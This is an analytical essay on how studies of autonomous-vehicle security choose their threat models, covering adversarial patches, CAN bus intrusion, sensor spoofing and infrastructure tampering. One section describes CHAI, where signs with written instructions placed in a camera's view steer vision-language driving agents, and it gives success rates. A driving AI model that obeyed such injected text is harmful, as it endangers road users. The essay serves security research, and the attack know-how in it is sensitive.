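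Gilmer and colleagues also suggest that a threat model is useful only if it contains no attack that is both practical and always successful. By that standard, a study of sign classifiers has a reason to leave out sign removal, since no improvement to the classifier could help. A manufacturer can't leave it out for that reason, because it has to protect the whole car.

### What attackers have done so far

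Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, extend the argument from stop signs to machine learning in general. Several of them work in industry, and they argue that attackers choose the cheapest method and that a deployed model is only one part of a larger system. One of their case studies is Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix learned models with other techniques. A spammer has to get past every layer without immediate feedback from any of them.

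In the slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades.

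The other case Apruzzese and colleagues give is a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners and the third-placed team both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Counting queries, as most research does, leaves out the time people spend. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

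None of these cases involves a car. Phishers and spammers make huge numbers of attempts, so a trick that takes little effort can be profitable even if it usually fails. Someone attacking a particular car may get only one attempt and would have more reason to prepare. Apruzzese and colleagues classify OpenPilot, the driver-assistance package that Sato and colleagues attacked, as an open system, one whose source code anyone can read. Under their own categories, an attacker of such a system can be well informed. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

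Better records of AI security incidents would help, but few exist. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* gathers 32 incidents and notes that published reports often omit important details about the company and its application. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) cites recent evidence of attacks on real systems, including bypassed malware detectors and failures of perception. We can no longer assume that attacks on machine learning happen only in laboratories, but this evidence doesn't show that the attackers used gradients.

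The best-known interference with robotaxis has been crude. In the summer of 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel publicised a way to stop driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed a Waymo car and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles.

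Attackers who used the cone did not need to know anything about the driving model except that the cone worked. Many threat models in perception research exclude this attack because the attacker has to touch the vehicle. The result fits a prediction by Marchiori and colleagues that general disruption will become easier as cars automate more tasks, even if causing one specific misclassification stays difficult.

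These cases show that people with little technical knowledge do interfere with robotaxis and can stop them, but the cases are poor evidence about capable attackers. The activists wanted publicity, and a burning car is hard to miss, so such incidents are almost certain to be recorded. A pattern that made a car misread the road might leave only an unexplained crash or sudden stop, which investigators could easily attribute to an ordinary perception failure.

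### Attacks that need no model weights

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, argues that real attackers lack access to a deployed model's gradients and that outsiders aren't meant to query it. But an attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This search takes the same form as a gradient attack but uses random choice instead of the gradient.

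*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses a search without gradients to attack vehicles controlled by vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The attacker places a sign with a written instruction in view of the vehicle's camera, aiming for the model to treat the text as a command. Unlike most adversarial patches, the sign is readable to people.

One target was DriveLM, a driving agent that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about six camera images and derives an action from the answers. Burbano and colleagues ran it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. A separate language model generated short instructions for the signs, and the target's responses showed which ones worked. A second search then chose the wording and colours together. Each sign had to work on several images, because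 an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will capture.

In this threat model, the attacker has no access to the target model's weights, architecture or training data, but can query the model and see its answers or output scores. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the developer gives the model. Burbano and colleagues call this black-box, which is accurate for the model's internals, but the attacker has partial knowledge of the driving system as a whole.

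With GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of tests on the DriveLM images used in the search. The table gives the results for new images and for a small robot car. The car had two things in its camera's view: another robot blocking the way and a printed sign with an instruction to go ahead.

| Test | Model | Chosen action without the sign | Chosen action with the sign |
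|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new street images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the other vehicle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the other vehicle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large. The effect on InternVL with street images is much less certain, because the model often chose the attacker's intended action even when there was no sign, and the reported error ranges overlap. The DriveLM tests used still images from a public dataset, so they measure the model's decisions, not how a car would drive. The robot's results also seem to come from individual photographs taken in different positions and lighting.

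Two further results from Burbano and colleagues support the case for assuming a less informed attacker. When they used InternVL's weights to optimise signs against it, the signs did essentially no better than those found by querying. In a separate test, where a drone had to choose a rooftop to land on, they tailored a sign to each image. Success on those images rose from about 73% to 84%, but on new images the tailored signs succeeded only 48% of the time, compared with 71% for signs designed to work across several views. Assuming that the attacker knows the exact view can therefore produce an attack that works less well in practice.

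Still, under Marchiori and colleagues' scheme, this attack needs both model output and physical implementation. Burbano and colleagues say that system prompts are often leaked or included in product documentation, which may be true of general-purpose models used through a public service. An outsider would probably find it much harder to get the prompt, or to query the model repeatedly, if the model ran only inside a company's cars.

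A study from September 2026 goes further, because its attack needs no search against a learned model. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance using two lenses a short way apart. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is then:

Z = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. If f is 700 pixels and B is 12 centimetres, a shift of 7 pixels means the object is 12 metres away, and a shift of 14 pixels means it is 6 metres away. A repeating pattern has many places that look alike, so the software can match the wrong pair and calculate the wrong distance. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated.

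The tests covered two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a system that combines stereo with laser readings, and two commercial cameras. On the ZED2, one of the cameras, simple repeating patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer than it was. These figures are errors in the camera's output and don't measure how far a car would misjudge its braking.

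The driving test did measure the effect on a vehicle. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the self-driving car's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. The tests with real vehicles took place at a controlled facility. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework, and that the attack also worked in simulation at up to 40 km/h. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Making an obstacle look farther away could be more dangerous, because the car might brake too late, but the braking test made an obstacle look too close.

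Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says that the same errors can arise naturally, for example from the regular stripes of a fence. As with the missing stop sign, manufacturers would need to deal with the problem even if nobody attacked a car. The attacker does need to know that the car relies on stereo cameras, and probably needs to know something about their geometry to control the size of the error.

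In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that naively repeated textures which misled stereo systems in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. This is a reason not to assume that any striped surface will fool a car. They optimised their textures and tested them as patches, whereas the driving test in Florida used a projector, so the two findings may well be compatible.

### Likelihood and the worst case

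Supporters of the informed attacker can accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend their assumption. A test with a weak attacker helps to estimate how likely harm is at present, while a test with a strong attacker helps to bound how much harm is possible. The expected harm over a year depends on three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm when it succeeds

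A weak-attacker test helps estimate how often attempts succeed, provided that its attacker resembles the people who are likely to try, but it doesn't measure how many attempts there will be. CHAI's 81.8% is a success rate under test conditions, and the chance that a given car will meet a malicious sign this year could still be close to zero. Estimating the number of attempts would require good incident records, and the existing ones mostly cover interference that was meant to be seen.

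Neither kind of test can replace the other. An expert might still succeed on a surface where a guessed pattern failed, and a stranger might not be able to repeat an expert's attack, such as the JackZebra hijacks, without help.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue in their slides that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. A manufacturer might reasonably install such a defence now, as long as it doesn't claim that the car is secure against someone who has studied the defence.

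Counting the people who could devise an attack may also understate how many could use it. Someone has to discover that a cone stops a robotaxi or work out which pattern misleads its camera, but others can copy the result from a video or print it from a file. If one well-informed person publishes a pattern that works on a common model of car, others can use it without knowing anything about the car.

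## Why wired access and software exploits are left out

Security researchers were taking control of ordinary cars through their internal networks years before adversarial stickers on stop signs became a research topic. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, connected to the internal network of a complete car. They could override the computers that ran its engine and brakes, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did.

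Critics replied that an attacker who can plug into a car can also cut its brake lines. A year later, much the same group accepted this criticism and looked for routes that needed no direct physical access. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues compromised a mass-produced sedan through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, a doctored song file, the hands-free Bluetooth system and a call to the car's cellular modem, and each route let them control the car's systems. The call worked from too far away to cut a brake line, and the researchers also tracked the car and listened to the people in it, which cutting a brake line wouldn't have let them do. They also pointed out that an attacker who broke into a dealership's computers could reach every car that came in for service.

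In the summer of 2015, Miller and Valasek took control of a Jeep remotely, an attack that *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) calls highly publicized. After that, it was hard to argue that such attacks required wired access.

Checkoway and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker, much like the one Sato and colleagues later assumed for their road patch. The attacker has a car of the same model as the victim's and can either reverse engineer it or buy the results from someone else. Checkoway and colleagues call this a technical capability and separate it from operational capabilities, which concern getting the malicious input to the victim's car. They considered their assumptions about knowledge minimal because they had no more access than that themselves.

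In most cars of 2011, steering was one of the few functions that computers did not control. A computer must steer a self-driving car, so an attacker with wired access or a software exploit can now control more of the vehicle. Even so, most studies of attacks on perception leave out both routes. A typical recent example is *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), in which the attacker paints a camouflage pattern on their own vehicle so that a car behind wrongly detects it cutting in and brakes. The attacker may know everything about the victim's perception model but may not use signal injection, software exploitation or any other direct intrusion.

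### If the attacker already controls the car

The most common justification for leaving these attacks out is that an attacker who can command the brakes has no reason to fool the camera. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) shows that such an attacker may need to know very little. According to the paper, the CAN bus, the car's internal network, does not authenticate messages, so any device with access to it can read all the traffic and overwrite any of it. The attacker uses a laptop and a CAN interface to record a long stretch of normal driving, then alters one signal in one message. The attack requires no model of how the car moves and no information about the system meant to detect attacks, and most of what a patch designer works hard to learn would be useless for it.

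*Too Afraid to Drive* justifies its physical-world scope by arguing that an attack with roadside objects is more realistic, because nobody has to break into the car and the objects can pass as harmless. That is a good reason to study roadside objects, but it doesn't show that break-ins are rare.

The argument about control has a gap, because a car contains many computers, and an intruder who reaches only some of them may not control the brakes. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) describes attackers who use a software exploit but control only the images a controller receives, which they alter by changing the camera's firmware or driver software, or by intercepting the link between camera and controller.

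### Malware that imitates detector noise

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker with partial access to the vehicle. The attacker knows the driving system's source code and uses malware called RoboTack to alter live camera images before they reach the driving software. The attacker cannot change the commands sent to the brakes and steering, because the researchers assume that the CAN bus, which carries those commands, is encrypted. They write that they "skirt the problem of defining the threat model" and ask only what an attacker with this access could do.

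RoboTack exploits how a car tracks other road users. A detector never places an object perfectly, so the tracker uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the object's position with each new noisy measurement. The filter is designed for errors that average out to zero. RoboTack shifts the detected position by no more than one standard deviation of the normal error, but always in the same direction. The tracked object drifts out of the lane even though no single error looks unusual.

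The malware also chooses its moment. Jha and colleagues measure danger by a safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. If the road is clear for 30 metres and the car needs 20, δ is 10 metres. A small neural network predicts how low δ would fall if the attack ran for a given number of camera frames. RoboTack attacks only if the prediction is low enough, and for as few frames as possible.

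The researchers ran about 2,000 simulations with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

| What the malware made the car perceive | Runs | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead disappears | 101 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| The vehicle ahead leaves the lane | 185 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| A crossing pedestrian disappears | 144 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| A crossing pedestrian moves out of the way | 138 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
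| A parked vehicle moves into the lane | 148 | 94.6% | Not measured |
| A pedestrian at the roadside moves into the lane | 135 | 78.5% | Not measured |
| Comparison: random object, timing and duration | 131 | 2.3% | 0% |

Across the four attacks that could cause a collision, 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) ended in a crash. Pooling the runs in the table gives a crash rate of about 83% for pedestrians and 22% for vehicles. The paper's summary gives 84.1% and 31.7%, which are the rates for the more successful attack on each. A "crash" seems to mean that δ fell to 4 metres or less, because the simulator stopped when objects got closer than that. The random attacks used a different traffic scenario, so the comparison with them is only rough.

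An attacker might prefer attacking perception to cutting the brakes because an investigator could easily put the crash down to an ordinary perception error, whereas a forged brake command might leave a record on the network. Jha and colleagues measured how long Apollo's detector loses sight of objects when nobody is attacking it, and kept RoboTack's disappearances within the 99th percentile of those natural lapses. They did not test whether this would fool investigators, and they measured the natural lapses in ten minutes of simulated driving.

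*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) also has an intruder alter camera images, and gives similar reasons for stealth: a person might look at the camera picture, and software might be watching for anomalies. But its attacker takes over one control unit and uses it to send false camera messages over the CAN bus, which does not authenticate them. The attacker may be able to send false steering commands the same way, in which case stealth is the only reason to alter the image instead. Jha and colleagues assume an encrypted bus, which rules out false steering commands. Each assumption may be true of some cars, so whether an intruder with control of a car's systems still needs to attack its perception depends partly on the car's internal network.

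### Perception and network attacks on one small vehicle

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* compares the two kinds of attack, assuming the attacker has already broken in. The researchers ran each attack ten times on a small wheeled robot that follows a track using one camera. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack.

FGSM alters the camera image with one gradient step, and PGD takes ten smaller steps. Other attacks added noise, swapped in a synthetic road image, delayed or dropped frames, or replaced the model's output before it reached the controller. One attack used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track, which did not require breaking into the system. Steering deviation in the table is the distance from the normal steering value, on the robot's own scale.

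| Attack | Steering deviation (mean ± standard deviation) | Increase in processing time | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| Model output replaced | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 0.419 ± 0.163 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Synthetic road image | 0.342 ± 0.072 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
| FGSM | 0.272 ± 0.113 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
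| Noise added to the image | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 ± 0.029 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

On average, replacing the output moved the steering most and took almost no computing time, as one would expect if control makes perception attacks unnecessary. But the results varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval, 0.226 to 1.220, includes the averages for PGD, FGSM, the synthetic image and the projector. Replacing the output is also the only attack whose steering deviation the paper does not mark as significantly different from normal driving. These ten runs therefore can't show that overriding the output reliably moves the steering more than fooling the model does.

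The projector result makes it harder to justify ranking attacks by access. Projected false lane lines moved the steering as much as FGSM did, although FGSM required the attacker to have complete knowledge of the model and access inside the software.

These results come from a robot with one camera and no defences, moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. The researchers did not measure whether it left the track, and they warn against using the figures to rank the attacks by severity, because the attacks have different aims.

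Another reason to keep the routes apart is that when a study mixes them, it is impossible to tell which weakness caused a failure. In this study, the robot's own processor had to compute PGD's altered images while driving, which took so long that PGD also worked as a denial-of-service attack. The steering deviation measured for PGD therefore reflects both the misleading images and their delay. Delays alone caused little deviation, so the altered images probably caused most of it, but the two effects might also make each other worse. The other attacks in the table are easier to interpret because the researchers ran them separately. This suggests that a study need not exclude software exploits altogether, provided that it also tests each route alone.

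### Different defences

A car maker defends its software and its models in different ways. Code signing stops a computer from running any program that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Network separation keeps the entertainment system from sending messages to the brakes, and intrusion detection checks for unusual traffic. None of these defenses would stop an attack that uses a sticker on the road, because the camera is working properly and sends a genuine image. A model that resists every adversarial patch would also not stop an intruder from replacing its output.

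This seems to be the best reason for a narrow scope, at least for a study meant to test a particular defence. The small-robot study proposes similar countermeasures: checking that steering commands are authentic, training the model on adversarial images, and discarding old frames when the system falls behind. It does not test any of them.

The division is less clear for malware like RoboTack. Authenticating the camera feed would address the malware's route into the system, and a tracker that detected errors consistently biased in one direction might address its effect. Such a tracker might also help against a physical pattern that causes the same drift. A team that studies only patches could miss that its defence might also work against malware, or that an intruder could disable it.

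*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) presents Hudson, a defence that gives the driving software's account of the scene to a large language model, which helps decide what the car should do. Because Hudson works from this account and not from the image, it makes no difference whether the attacker used a printed patch or a light. But the paper assumes cryptographically secure communication between Hudson and the driving software, so that nobody can change Hudson's inputs or outputs. Some other defence therefore has to prevent tampering, and a car maker that installed Hudson without secure communication would not get the protection the paper describes.

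### "Existing techniques"

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) give a more definite reason in *SpecGuard* for leaving out software and communication exploits, saying that existing techniques can handle them. SpecGuard helps drones and rovers recover from sensor attacks such as false GPS signals. It runs in the vehicle's trusted computing base, the part of the system that everything else relies on to be secure, and the researchers say this reduces its exposure to such exploits. They assume the attacker knows the vehicle's hardware and software in full, so the exclusion limits only what the attacker can do.

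That is reasonable for a paper about recovering from sensor attacks, but it would need more support as a claim about road vehicles. Dash and colleagues don't make that claim, and they leave out some laser-scanner and camera attacks because those target cars. The existence of a technique also doesn't show that a given car has it. In 2020, Jha and colleagues considered it safe to assume an encrypted CAN bus because many commercial products had one, but *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* still assumes an unauthenticated bus in 2026. A perception study can leave the question open, but its results then apply only to cars whose network security somebody else has checked.

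### The same omission from the software side

Researchers who study vehicle software often leave out attacks on perception. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, argue that designers should secure the vehicle as a whole and that studying attacks in isolation can be badly misleading. They nonetheless exclude adversarial deep learning because they consider it the wrong kind of attacker model for analysing the vehicle's overall operation. This exclusion was perhaps easier to defend in 2018 than now, when one learned model may produce the whole driving path.

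Two 2026 studies of Autoware, the open-source driving system, exclude slightly different sets of attacks. In the August study, by Haque and colleagues, the attacker works only through software and cannot touch the car or its surroundings. The September study, *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), again excludes physical sensor spoofing, along with hardware attacks, side channels and supply-chain compromise. Unlike the August study, it does not list adversarial perturbations among its exclusions, and it lets the attacker supply false messages from other vehicles or the roadside as long as the driving software receives them.

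| | August study | September study (*LLMSec-AV*) |
|---|---|---|
| False data sent to a software module | Included | Included |
| Changed maps | Included | Included |
| Messages from other vehicles or the roadside | Excluded | Included |
| Physical sensor spoofing | Excluded | Excluded |
| Adversarial perturbations of perception models | Excluded | Not named |

Neither study excludes false sensor data itself. In the August study, an attacker may feed a false sensor stream to a perception module through the software but may not produce the same stream by shining a laser at the car. The exclusion depends on how the false data gets in, even though the module might behave identically in both cases.

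*LLMSec-AV* includes an example of a failure that research on perception would never find. A steering program limits commands by checking whether each one is above the maximum or below the minimum. It then receives a message containing "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Comparing this value with either limit gives false, so the command passes both checks and reaches the steering. The perception model hasn't made an error, so adversarial training would not help. The researchers use this example to illustrate a class of weakness, not to report a confirmed vulnerability in Autoware.

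Such weaknesses are hard to find. In the September study, language models located up to 76% of 46 known weaknesses, while three of the four conventional analysis tools found none and the other found one. The August study selected 740 suspicious places in the code and had language models write programs to test them. It confirmed no weakness, mostly because the test programs failed to build or did not run the real code. The researchers say this doesn't show that Autoware is safe. But these two studies offer less direct evidence that software exploits cause harm on the road than the threat model might suggest.

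### Both kinds of attack on one Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports a software attack and several perception attacks on the same Model S. The researchers had found a way to take over the Autopilot computer remotely, and used it to steer the car with a gamepad. They first had to get past the car's protections, which separated the computer from the steering network and checked each command's counter and timestamp. They could then steer without limits when the car was parked or using adaptive cruise control at high speed, but after a shift from reverse to drive they could steer only at around 8 km/h.

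The perception attacks had mixed results. An image on a screen in view of the camera started the windscreen wipers on a dry day. Hiding a lane line took patches so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them, and they concluded that the lane detection was fairly robust in this respect. Creating a fake lane took only a few small stickers at a junction, which led the car, with Autosteer on, towards the lane for oncoming traffic.

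The repairs also differed. Tesla fixed the vulnerability in the Autopilot computer with a software update. For the false lane, Tencent Keen Security Lab suggested that the car should recognise and ignore lanes that lead into oncoming traffic. That would change how the car uses the model's output, and it could work even if the stickers still fooled the model.

The report stresses that the wiper and lane attacks did not require breaking into the target car, but the researchers did break into a car to develop them. Control of its Autopilot computer let them feed in their own images and read the network's output, which took a second or more per attempt for the wiper attack. They still treated the network as a black box, because Tesla had converted it to a compact form with some private components. An attacker at the roadside would have had far less access.

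A threat model that excludes software exploits may therefore exclude them only against the victim's car, as in the lane attack, or also against a car of the attacker's own during preparation. Perception papers that assume an informed attacker usually need the narrower exclusion, because reverse engineering a similar car or copying the weights from its computer may well involve such exploits.

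## Why sensor spoofing and infrastructure tampering are left out

Besides wired access and software exploits, the JackZebra study excludes two classes of attack that happen entirely outside the car's computers. Sun and colleagues leave out "attacks that directly target sensors", such as false satellite signals, and attacks that "modify or tamper with transportation infrastructure", such as traffic signs, lane markings and traffic signals. Neither kind of attack gives anyone control of the brakes. Someone who sends false laser returns, for example, still has to deceive the car, much like someone with a printed pattern. The argument that an intruder who controls the brakes has no need to fool the camera therefore doesn't apply to these exclusions.

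### Misleading a model and falsifying a sensor

If someone puts an adversarial patch on a stop sign, the camera records the scene correctly but the model misinterprets the image. Sensor spoofing makes the data false, so even a model that interpreted it perfectly could detect an obstacle on an empty road.

Laser scanners, usually called LiDAR, are a common target. A scanner sends out a pulse of light and times the reflection. The distance is:

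d = c × Δt / 2

Here c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay, which the formula halves because the light travels out and back. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface about 30 metres away. If the scanner accepts an attacker's pulse after 100 nanoseconds, it records a point 15 metres away where there is nothing.

According to *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023), Petit and colleagues attacked a car's camera and LiDAR in 2015 using cheap, widely available parts such as laser pointers and LEDs. Shin and colleagues then made false points appear closer to the victim than the attacker's equipment was. In 2019, Cao and colleagues deceived the LiDAR perception of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, with a 75% success rate.

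The attack by Cao and colleagues also misled a model. Shen and colleagues list it among the attacks that position false points to fool the object detector. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that a spoofer can add only a limited number of points, but a few well-chosen ones may be enough to make the detector report an object. Because an attack can be both sensor spoofing and perception-level, a study's focus on learned models is not by itself a reason to leave spoofing out.

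False satellite signals can make a car's localization wrong even if its perception is working perfectly. A receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites. Xu, Han and colleagues point out in *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* that GPS signals lack authentication. A stronger false signal can make the receiver lose track of the real satellites and follow the attacker's signal. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signal takes over gradually, so the reported position drifts without an obvious jump.

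Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps shifting the reported position slightly until the vehicle arrives at the wrong destination. JackZebra has the same goal, so its threat model excludes a rival method, position spoofing, as well as an unrelated one. Spoofing may well be less reliable. Zhang and colleagues say that attackers can often control the false position only to within metres, and that modern driving systems also use motion sensors, LiDAR and cameras to locate the car. Still, a robotaxi company can't learn from the JackZebra results which method of diverting its cars it should worry about first.

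Light aimed at a camera can blind it or add something to the image. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) reports that the power needed to blind a camera rises very steeply with distance, so an LED must be within a few metres of the camera and works only in the dark. It argues that an attacker doesn't need to blind the camera completely if a bright spot is enough to mislead the perception software. The researchers overlaid an artificial spot on camera data, which tests the spot's effect but not whether anyone could keep a light on a moving lens.

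### Equipment, aim, hardware and defences

Equipment cost is now a weak reason for leaving out satellite spoofing. Xu and colleagues price a complete satellite simulator at $20,000 to $50,000, but they also cite an attack that used a pen-sized transmitter costing $223, with an example range of 40 metres. JackZebra needs a second vehicle with a large screen on the back, which would cost far more than the transmitter. Cost is a somewhat better reason for leaving out laser spoofing of LiDAR, which Xu and colleagues put in their highest price band, above $1,000. They put stickers in their lowest, below $100.

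A better reason, at least for lasers, is that a moving car is hard to hit. *You Can't See Me* (2022) presents an attack that makes real obstacles disappear from LiDAR data, and it lists several limitations. The scan is sparser at a distance and so harder to synchronise with, a faster car requires more precise aim, and the attack affects only one LiDAR at a time. The researchers did test it against a moving vehicle with basic tracking equipment, so these limitations make the attack less reliable but don't show that it is impossible.

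Zhang and colleagues say that faking an object within 5 metres of the car is also still difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors, because a nearby object should produce a dense and detailed set of points. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Blinded by the Beam* that earlier laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

The designer of a printed pattern can prepare in advance for changing distances and angles, but an attacker using a laser has to adjust for them while the car is moving. Aim matters much less for satellite spoofing because a radio signal spreads over an area, but the false signal has to match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing.

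Another reason for excluding spoofing is that it depends on the sensor's hardware, but adversarial patches have a similar limitation. LiDAR units differ in wavelength, pulse width and timing, so equipment that fools one may not fool another, and a patch may not transfer to a different perception model. An attacker who can buy a car to study its software can presumably also study its LiDAR. Some radar attacks don't require studying the sensor beforehand, because the attacker estimates the signal's parameters by observing it.

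A spoofing attack may depend less on the perception model. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the "frustum attack", which keeps false LiDAR points consistent with the camera data. This black-box attack compromised six perception designs, three that used LiDAR alone and three that combined it with a camera. Anyone studying how much an attacker needs to know about the model would lose a useful comparison by leaving it out.

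The best reason for a narrow scope is that many defences against spoofing belong in the sensor. According to Zhang and colleagues, newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, and some defences for satellite positioning compare signals from several receivers. These measures would not stop an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign. A team testing whether adversarial training protects a sign detector can reasonably leave out false laser returns.

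That reason is weaker for a defence that compares sensors. If the LiDAR reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the disagreement is suspicious whether a spoofer or a strangely shaped object caused it. Researchers who propose such a check have little reason to test it against only one of these causes. Zhang and colleagues also cite attacks on the newer LiDARs, so sensor-level protection isn't complete.

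There is little evidence on how well using several sensors protects a car. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combined sensors. Dash and colleagues let their attacker disturb only one sensor at a time, because interfering with several on a moving vehicle is hard. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), which has a similar aim, lets the attacker manipulate any number of sensors.

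The assumption about a single sensor may be getting harder to defend. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) combined an infrared laser attack on the camera with LiDAR spoofing in a digital simulation, and both sensors reported the same phantom object. Agreement between sensors therefore doesn't guarantee that an object is real, but the simulation doesn't show that anyone could coordinate the two beams on a road.

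At least one developer of self-driving technology, Plus (2026), doesn't want to leave the problem to the sensor maker. It argues that engineers design safety mechanisms for random faults, not deliberate deception. For example, localization software that accepts noisy measurements as plausible updates is helpful in a tunnel, but it can also accept a false satellite signal. Plus offers no experiment to support its argument, but the argument fits the way a carry-off attack works.

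### Two meanings of infrastructure

Sun and colleagues use "infrastructure" for signs, markings and signals, which a car detects with its cameras. The word can also mean the maps and networks that serve vehicles, and roadside units, which are computers that exchange messages with passing cars. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) groups roadside-unit compromise, tampering with the environment and adversarial visual input as kinds of tampering, although they reach the car in different ways.

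A car can reject a forged radio message by checking its cryptographic signature, but a painted sign has no signature, so the car has to judge it by its appearance and surroundings. A compromised roadside unit is harder to defend against than a simple forgery because it may hold valid keys, which it could use to sign false messages.

*From Threat to Trust* studies an attack through such a network. In cooperative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect, and a learned model combines the contributions. The paper's attack, SOMBRA, makes objects disappear from the combined result. It succeeded 99% of the time with changes of less than 1%, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the honest participants other than the victim. Its method is close to those in research on adversarial examples, but a study that excludes attacks on networks would leave it out. Zhang and colleagues exclude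 such attacks and consider only sensor attacks on a single vehicle.

Attacks on maps can fall under either meaning. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a single flashlight or adversarial patch at the roadside corrupted the map a car was building as it drove. The attacker changed the scene, but the lasting error was in the map. Researchers who exclude map tampering from a threat model should therefore state whether they mean only edits to the stored data.

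Sun and colleagues exclude infrastructure manipulation, but their wording also covers stickers on a stop sign, which are a standard perception attack. The exclusion does not affect JackZebra, whose patches appear on the attacker's own vehicle, but a study of patched signs that used the same wording would rule out its own experiment.

A workable test for tampering is whether a human driver would still understand the sign. A pattern that leaves "STOP" readable would be an attack on perception, while covering or replacing the sign would be tampering. The dirt-like road patch of Sato and colleagues would also be a perception attack, since it leaves the lane lines visible, as would the small stickers that made a Tesla detect a lane where people would see none. The test is vague when a sticker hides half the sign, but it is still clearer than a rule based on the word "infrastructure".

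### A sign, a road, a car and a signal controller

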